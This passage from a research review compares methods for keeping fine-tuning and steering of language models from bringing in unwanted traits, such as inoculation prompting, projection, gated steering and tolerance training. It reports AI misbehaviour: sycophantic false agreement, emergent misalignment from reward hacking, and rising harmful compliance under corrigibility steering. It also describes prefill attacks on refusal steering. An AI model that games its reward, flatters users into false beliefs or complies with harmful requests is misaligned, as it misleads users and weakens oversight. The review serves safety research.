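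The plain adapter showed no such leaks, apart from a small one already present in the original model. The gated adapter leaked weakly in one of three tests. The complementary adapter leaked clearly in two, though less than inoculation prompting. These leaks offset some of the gates' gain in the wanted trait.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address the same failure with a method called stratified inoculation prompting. In ordinary inoculation prompting, every example carries the instruction, so the model never sees how to behave without it. The stratified version needs a small share of clean examples that show only the wanted trait, which in the main experiment was 250 of 5,000, or 5%. The researchers repeated each clean example five times, so that these examples filled a quarter of the training run, and gave them varied prompts that didn't ask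 for the unwanted trait. Some prompts were neutral or stated unrelated facts about things like honey, while others asked for the opposite behaviour or rejected the inoculation prompt. The mixed examples kept the inoculation prompt.

Each cell in the table shows the wanted trait's score followed by the unwanted trait's score, both out of 100 and measured under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt. The results in every column except the last are based on the same 250 clean examples.

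| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Ordinary training | Inoculation prompting | Stratified version | All data clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 100 / 69 | 94 / 47 | 95 / 23 | 100 / 21 |
| French / capital letters | 32 / 83 | 53 / 12 | 71 / 5 | 67 / 5 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 83 / 67 | 68 / 16 | 81 / 11 | 85 / 20 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 84 / 82 | 77 / 58 | 83 / 23 | 82 / 27 |
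| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 90 / 90 | 88 / 77 | 80 / 17 | 83 / 5 |
| Conditional advice / dangerous medical advice | 85 / 95 | 83 / 73 | 90 / 23 | 87 / 18 |

Inoculation prompting alone did little to reduce harmful advice. The original model had a sycophancy score of 28, which ordinary training raised, and inoculation prompting alone removed only about half of that increase. The stratified version brought sycophancy below the original score. It also reduced emergent misalignment. After medical training, for example, the rate fell from 29% to 11%, compared with 4% in the original model.

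Testing with only the plain prompt also missed some of the leakage. After inoculation prompting, the score for capitals was 12 under that prompt but averaged 31 over six families of prompts that never asked for capitals. The stratified version averaged 5. It was less successful for financial advice, scoring 29 over the same kinds of prompts, compared with 79 for inoculation prompting and 4 for clean data. These scores all measure behaviour that the prompts didn't request. The stratified model still scored 91 for capitals under the original inoculation prompt, which did request them.

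A developer with 250 clean examples could also train on those alone and discard the rest. For sycophancy this worked just as well, giving scores of 94 for self-introductions and 22 for sycophancy after a single pass. Historical context was harder to learn and reached only 40. Repeating the 250 examples for the full length of training closed most of this gap on average and left less leakage than the stratified method, but nearly half of the resulting financial model's responses were too garbled to score. The mixed examples therefore help mainly when the wanted trait takes a lot of training to learn.

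The method works less well when mixed examples are mistaken for clean ones. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced 5% of the clean examples with mixed ones, average leakage rose from 22 to 30, and at 25% it reached 44. Mistakenly putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt did almost no harm, so it is safer to treat an uncertain example as mixed. The researchers made these errors at random, but a real filter would probably miss the subtle cases of flattery, which might do more damage than a random selection.

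### The methods side by side

The entries for steering, CAFT, the KL penalty and the adapters come from Riché and colleagues' comparison. Dymkiewicz and colleagues didn't test any of these methods, so the stratified method can't be ranked against them.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Wanted trait kept | Unwanted trait suppressed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that brings out the unwanted trait | Usually most of it | Anywhere from slightly to almost fully | The trait returns under other prompts; a prompt may supply the wanted trait too |
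| Stratified inoculation prompting | The same prompt and a small, reliably clean set | More than with inoculation prompting in five of six cases | Much more than with inoculation prompting | Mislabelled clean examples; some leakage remains |
| Preventative steering | A vector for the unwanted trait | Much of it | Moderately | The vector may contain the wanted trait; it failed on one of three traits that prompts couldn't bring out |
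| CAFT | Directions for the unwanted concept, and someone to interpret them | A worse trade-off on average | A worse trade-off on average | Training may use directions that developers missed |
| Plain inoculation adapter | Examples of the unwanted trait alone | Less than with prompting or steering | Most strongly | Weak learning of the wanted trait |
| Gated adapter | The same examples | About as much as with steering | More than with steering | Slight leakage under other prompts |
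| Complementary adapter | The same examples | About as much as in ordinary training | About as much as with steering | Clearer leakage, and less coherent text in some tests |
| KL penalty | Only neutral text | Worst trade-off overall | Worst trade-off overall | It holds back wanted and unwanted changes alike |

Every method except the KL penalty requires developers to know which side effect they want to prevent. Unlearning a known link has the same limitation.

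### Would any of this help with warmth?

In most of these datasets, the responses show the unwanted trait. Warmth training is different because Ibrahim and colleagues had their responses rewritten with the facts intact, so a model that begins to agree with false beliefs probably didn't copy this from the examples. An inoculation prompt for false agreement would therefore describe something the responses don't do.

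It could still work, because the "malicious, evil" prompt prevented a trait that the training examples didn't show directly. Training on insecure code or a fondness for recorder solos led to broad malice, although neither kind of example expressed it. If such examples are evidence about the assistant's character, the prompt already explains them. Warm responses may likewise suggest someone who tells people what they want to hear, and a prompt describing such a person might explain them too.

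In the closest experiment, on sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a very small model, on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model praises and confirms the answer. The user was always right, but the trained model also confirmed wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the prompt during training reduced this, both on the same task and on others. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

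By contrast, prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it agreed with wrong answers at least as often as before. This suggests that an inoculation prompt for warmth should ask for false agreement rather than flattery. The comparison with warmth is limited, because every response in that dataset agreed with the user about something, which many warm responses don't do.

The failed attempt to keep empathy while removing playfulness is a reason for doubt. A prompt about a people-pleaser would probably also make the original model warmer, and the formula predicts that training would then teach less warmth. A prompt for false agreement in a flat, businesslike tone might avoid this. Developers can check before training by measuring how much warmth and false agreement each candidate prompt brings out. Trying such a prompt also carries little risk. When Wichers and colleagues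 inoculated data that didn't contain the unwanted behaviour, they found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, though the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

An adapter might separate warmth from false agreement more cleanly, since developers could train it on cold responses that endorse false beliefs. The stratified method would need warm responses without false agreement, and a carefully made warm dataset consists almost entirely of these. But the dataset may lack conversations in which the model kindly corrects a user who is wrong. Shi and colleagues' adaptive-tone data included about 700 firm responses of roughly this sort, and adding more of them may be simpler than inoculation.

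These experiments all used SFT. In RL the model writes its own responses, so a prompt that asks for cheating makes it cheat more, and training can then reward that cheating. The method can still help. Riché and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which it reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90%. They also describe a variant by Azarbal and colleagues in which the model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, and is then trained on them under a prompt that encourages it.

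## Steering methods that try to limit side effects

Preventative steering uses a vector only during training. When developers steer a model in use, the vector remains active and its side effects continue. The simplest remedy is to subtract the part of the vector that points towards the unwanted behaviour.

### Subtracting the overlap

As before, let t be the direction for warmth and s the direction for agreement, each of length 1. Projection replaces t with

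t′ = t − (t · s)s

With a cosine of 0.4, adding 5t moved the activation 2 units along s. Adding 5t′ doesn't move it along s, but it still moves it 5 × (1 − 0.4²) = 4.2 units along t.

To get back to 5 units, developers have to raise the coefficient. If c is the cosine, the squared length of the new vector is 1/(1 − c²) times that of the original, and general damage grows roughly with squared length. At c = 0.4 that means 19% more damage, but at c = 0.8 it means 2.8 times as much. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports overlaps this large, from 0.7 to 0.85, between directions for different human values, and the easiest values to steer were also the most entangled.

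Projection guarantees that the vector adds nothing along s at the layer where developers apply it, but the model may still agree with users more than before. In the earlier example where warmth depended on the first number and agreement on the sum of both, the two steering vectors were already at right angles, so projection would leave the warmth vector, (1, 0), unchanged and it would still raise agreement. Subtracting its component along (1, 1), the direction that agreement responds to, would instead give (0.5, −0.5), which raises warmth by half as much and doesn't change agreement.

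Ong and colleagues found a way to estimate which activation directions affect a behaviour without steering the model. They used ordinary text to learn a map W, which predicts how an activation changes over the next four or five layers, and a probe r for each behaviour, which detects the behaviour at the later layer. The forecast side effect of a vector v is (Wv) · r. In 68% to 78% of the cases where it forecast the largest effects, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its effect on refusal. Ong and colleagues used their method only to forecast side effects, but developers could also use it to choose which directions to project out.

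In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) tested projection on a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards corrigibility raised its compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. Using projection to remove the refusal direction from the vector undid only part of this increase. On Llama-3.1-8B, it also weakened the vector's effect on corrigibility.

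Removing the part of a steering vector that wanted and unwanted effects share weakens the wanted effect when it depends on that part. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes vectors built from a model's answers that steered much less reliably after the researchers projected out one component. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports a more extreme case with vectors that steer attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Removing a few directions, which accounted for only 20% of the variation in ordinary text, protected the model's other abilities but largely eliminated the steering, because redirecting attention produced both the wanted effect and the damage.

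Researchers can also remove s from the model's activations at every layer and token, instead of from the vector. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) treats these as two separate tests, because a vector with s removed may still act through s in later layers. Removing s from the activations would block that route, but it would also remove any activity along s that the model produces without steering. In the case of agreement, this could reduce the model's agreement with users who are right. Neither method can remove a direction that researchers haven't found, which may be why the links that Hahm and colleagues created with invented characters remained after projection.

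### Searching for a better vector

Aravindan's group had more success by searching for a new vector. They start from the original one and adjust it to minimise

‖z(new) − z(original)‖² on useful prompts + λ‖z(new) − z(none)‖² on harmful prompts

where z is the activation at a later layer under the new vector, the original vector or no steering. The new vector keeps the original's length. Because the comparison happens further on in the model, the search takes account of nonlinear processing that projection ignores. It needed only 32 prompts of each kind. On both models, the new vectors kept the intended effect and brought harmful compliance back to roughly the unsteered level.

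The same method made a refusal vector more selective on Qwen, but not on Llama once steering strength is taken into account. On Llama, the plain refusal vector cut compliance with harmful requests from 25.3% to 15.3% and full answers to harmless ones from 43.7% to 39.0%. With the optimised vector, the figures were 20.3% and 41.0%. The plain vector would do about as well at half strength, if its effects grow linearly with strength. Qwen answered about 10 percentage points more of the harmless requests with the optimised vector than it would with a plain vector weakened to give the same level of harmful compliance.

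Aravindan and colleagues point out that the method can fail when the wanted change should also appear in the protected responses. For example, a model steered towards Spanish ought to refuse harmful requests in Spanish, but the second term pulls its refusals back towards English. Steering towards warmth has the same problem, because a search that protected plain corrections of false beliefs would also discourage warm corrections.

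### Steering only some inputs

Conditional steering leaves the vector alone and restricts when it applies. The usual version compares the activation for the prompt with a condition vector c:

h′ = h + αv if cos(h_prompt, c) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

Researchers set the threshold θ using prompts that should and shouldn't trigger the steering. Siu and colleagues added such a gate to the five methods in SteeringSafety and dropped their usual limit on how much steering could change ordinary outputs. When used against refusal, this conditional steering was as effective as steering with no limit, and entanglement stayed close to its level with the limit. For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement.

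Gated steering did worse on bias, because the bias questions looked too much like the ordinary instructions used for calibration and the gate opened too often. Gating also can't prevent side effects on inputs that do open the gate. When Siu and colleagues used gated steering against one kind of hallucination in Llama, the model still refused fewer harmful requests, agreed with more toxic statements and made worse moral judgements.

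Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, used a gate to steer Llama-2-7B towards refusal only when a prompt looked suspicious, and measured how often the gate made mistakes. A simple classifier that read the model's activations left 80% of ordinary questions unsteered and flagged 67% of the prompts in a collection of attacks and problematic requests. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, left all the ordinary questions unsteered and flagged 70% of the collection, but roughly doubled the memory needed. With the gates, the steered model answered ordinary questions much better than it did without them, and resisted attacks slightly less.

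For warmth, a gate might not protect the users who most need it. The obvious condition for opening the gate is that the user sounds upset, but Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest average loss of accuracy with sad users. The gate would spare everyone else, while a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat would still get the full side effect.

### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can steer with a sparse autoencoder feature, found without labelled examples, instead of a difference-in-means vector. For example, they might look for a feature that is active on texts about gender bias and add only that feature's direction.

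Researchers hoped that steering with a model's internal features would have fewer side effects. In a 2024 Anthropic case study on social bias, features had a usable range of steering strengths, but some also had unexpected effects on other biases. This can happen because researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, while its effect depends on how later layers use it.

Later tests haven't strengthened the case for steering with these features. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain difference-in-means vectors steered better than the features did in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering with harmless features weakened a model's safeguards. It also describes a method by Chalnev and colleagues that learns how steering vectors change every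 feature, then constructs a vector that raises the chosen feature and disturbs the others as little as possible. The features may be better suited to measuring side effects, as in this method, than to steering the model directly.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

The main proposal by Stickland and colleagues was to change the model so that steering disturbs it less. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary questions while steering it with randomly chosen vectors at random strengths, and minimised

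average over vectors of KL(steered model ‖ original model without steering)

This training could have taught the model to ignore steering altogether, but the vectors still worked on attacks, which looked nothing like the training questions. The model mostly ignores the vector on ordinary inputs and responds to it on strange ones, as if the training had built a condition into the weights.

Their results allow a comparison at equal target strength. One test used prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and leaves the model to continue it. Without steering, these attacks succeeded against the original model 92% of the time, and the model scored 6.53 out of 10 for the quality of its ordinary answers.

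| Attacks that still succeed | Quality, original model steered | Quality, trained model steered |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| 74% | 4.67 | 5.17 |

The training recovered about two thirds of the quality lost to mild steering, but only about a quarter of the much larger loss from stronger steering. The attack test used 50 requests, so the matches are approximate.

The paper's headline result is a 44% reduction in successful attacks from combining training for tolerance with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The detailed results show a smaller benefit. On the researchers' own collection of attacks, the success rate fell from 20.3% to 13.5% with both kinds of training and steering, and to 13.4% with only DPO and steering. Adding the training for tolerance raised answer quality from 6.17 to 6.30 but did not reduce successful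 attacks any further.

More encouragingly, the tolerance carried over to a different kind of vector. The random vectors came from concepts such as crime and anger. When the researchers instead steered the same model against sycophancy, it chose the user's suggested answer 45% less often and became more accurate.

In its original form, the method would not suit warmth, because it trains the model to ignore the steering vector on harmless inputs, where developers want warmth. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying which effect to keep. They replace part of one layer with a transcoder, which does the same computation through tens of thousands of sparse features, and train it while steering 256 of those features. The training rewards the target behaviour, penalises changes in responses to harmful requests, and keeps the unsteered model close to the original. Developers can then fit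 an ordinary steering vector to the new layer.

Yu and colleagues tested this on corrigibility, with plain contrastive vectors and with the optimised vectors from *OPIUM*. The target score is the model's average probability of choosing the corrigible answer to a question. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Steering | Corrigibility | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 77.1 | 11.4 |
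| | Plain vector | 80.3 | 45.9 |
| | Optimised vector | 80.7 | 38.9 |
| | Plain vector, trained layer | 79.5 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 76.7 | 17.2 |
| | Plain vector | 83.2 | 25.8 |
| | Optimised vector | 80.8 | 17.4 |
| | Plain vector, trained layer | 82.2 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 73.2 | 10.9 |
| | Plain vector | 81.5 | 32.8 |
| | Optimised vector | 81.4 | 26.3 |
| | Plain vector, trained layer | 84.1 | 12.3 |

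On the Gemma models, the plain and optimised vectors had almost the same target effect, so their side effects are directly comparable. Optimising the vector removed only 20% to 30% of the increase in harmful compliance. It removed much more on Llama, one of the two models on which Aravindan and colleagues had developed it, but also weakened the target effect. The trained layer removed over 90% of the increase on both Gemma models and brought harmful compliance on Llama below its unsteered level. The harmful requests in these tests came from three datasets not used in training.

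Part of the advantage comes from the new layer rather than from better steering. On Gemma-3-12B, installing the layer raised corrigibility from 73.2% to 78.2% before any steering. The vector then added another 5.9 points, compared with 8.3 on the original model. A vector that adds less corrigibility would probably also do less damage.

The protection also covers only the behaviours developers specify. The main tests measured responses to direct harmful requests. They didn't include the adversarial prompts on which Goyal and Daumé found the largest losses, and they didn't measure sycophancy or any other behaviour. The main comparison doesn't include a transcoder without this training, so it can't show how much the sparse features contribute.

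### Learning several traits in sequence

When developers steer a model towards several traits at once, the steering vectors can interfere with each other. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* describes Sequential Adaptive Steering, which learns the vectors one after another. The researchers train a classifier to tell examples high in a trait from examples low in it, and use the classifier's weights as the steering vector. For each later trait, they train a new classifier on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations with the earlier vectors added at random strengths.

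If extraversion comes first and agreeableness second, the extraversion vector shifts agreeable and disagreeable examples alike. An example's position along that vector then barely helps predict agreeableness, so the classifier learns to rely on other directions. Researchers are balancing the activations, much as they might balance the texts in a contrastive dataset. This method reduced the cosine similarities between the finished vectors.

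The main test steered Llama-3-8B towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to a 44-item questionnaire from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and a large rise suggests the text is becoming incoherent.

| Version | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
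| Vectors learned in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Vectors learned separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| In sequence, at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The separately learned vectors moved the three traits by a combined 0.73 points and nearly tripled perplexity, while the sequential ones moved them by 3.30 points and raised perplexity much less. Because the sequential method did better on both measures, the comparison needs no adjustment for strength. The choice of layers mattered as much as the sequence, since the vectors had almost no useful effect at random layers. Scores on two tests of truthfulness and common sense did not change.

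This is good evidence that the vectors interfere less with one another, but weaker evidence about untargeted traits. The ablation doesn't include scores for openness or conscientiousness, although the researchers report that untargeted traits stayed near their baseline on Mistral-7B. One sample response suggests some spillover. When given a statement that measures openness, about having few artistic interests, the steered model replied that it was a diva who always had to be the star of the show.

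### Splitting sycophancy into parts

All these methods take the target behaviour as given. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether sycophancy is a single behaviour. They separated sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise (flattering the user whether or not the claim is right).

Their data consisted of arithmetic problems and simple facts. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether praise was present. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so a wrong answer couldn't simply mean that the model didn't know the right one. They then computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour at every layer.

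In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in general at first, and to represent agreeing with a truth differently from going along with a falsehood only in later layers. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both directions throughout.

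Steering with the three vectors changed mainly the intended behaviour. Each cell gives the average change in that behaviour across layers, then the average of the largest change in either of the others, in percentage points:

| Steering vector | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
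| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The separation remained when the researchers first projected the other two behaviours out of the vector. But this test could hardly have detected the most likely link, which is a single tendency to agree. If that tendency existed, raising sycophantic agreement should also raise genuine agreement, and lowering genuine agreement should also lower sycophantic agreement. The unsteered models already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement could not rise and sycophantic agreement could barely fall.

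On harder questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B went along with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its responses and agreed with true claims in 6.2%, so both kinds of agreement could rise or fall. The sycophantic-agreement vector's intended effect was 4.5 times its largest side effect, and the genuine-agreement vector's was 2.9 times. The two kinds of agreement are still separable, but much less cleanly than the results on simple problems suggested.

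Results were mixed in conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief. The sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, and the genuine-agreement vector only 0.02 turns earlier. But the number of times the model changed sides rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the first vector and 0.10 with the second. Neither vector affected praise, and this separation between agreement and praise was the most consistent in the study.

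Targeting narrower behaviours can remove some entanglement. A vector built from examples labelled only "sycophantic" may combine agreement and praise, and subtracting it could also make a model less willing to agree with users who are right. A more precise label can eliminate the part of that side effect that comes from the label, but it can't separate behaviours that the model itself links. The 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues studied were already narrow, and many still affected one another. Splitting targets also adds more possible links to check, since three behaviours can affect one another in 6 ways and 67 in 4,422.

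People may not divide sycophancy the way the vectors do. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats open praise and subtler affirmation of the user as more and less explicit forms of the same tendency. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), human ratings of chatbots produced three components, uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, all part of one overall construct. Raters saw excitement as positive and obsequiousness as negative, and chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic. These findings are about how people perceive responses, so they don't contradict the existence of separate directions inside a model. But they make it harder to judge whether steering has worked, because someone rating a steered model's warmth may be responding partly to the flattery developers were trying to remove.
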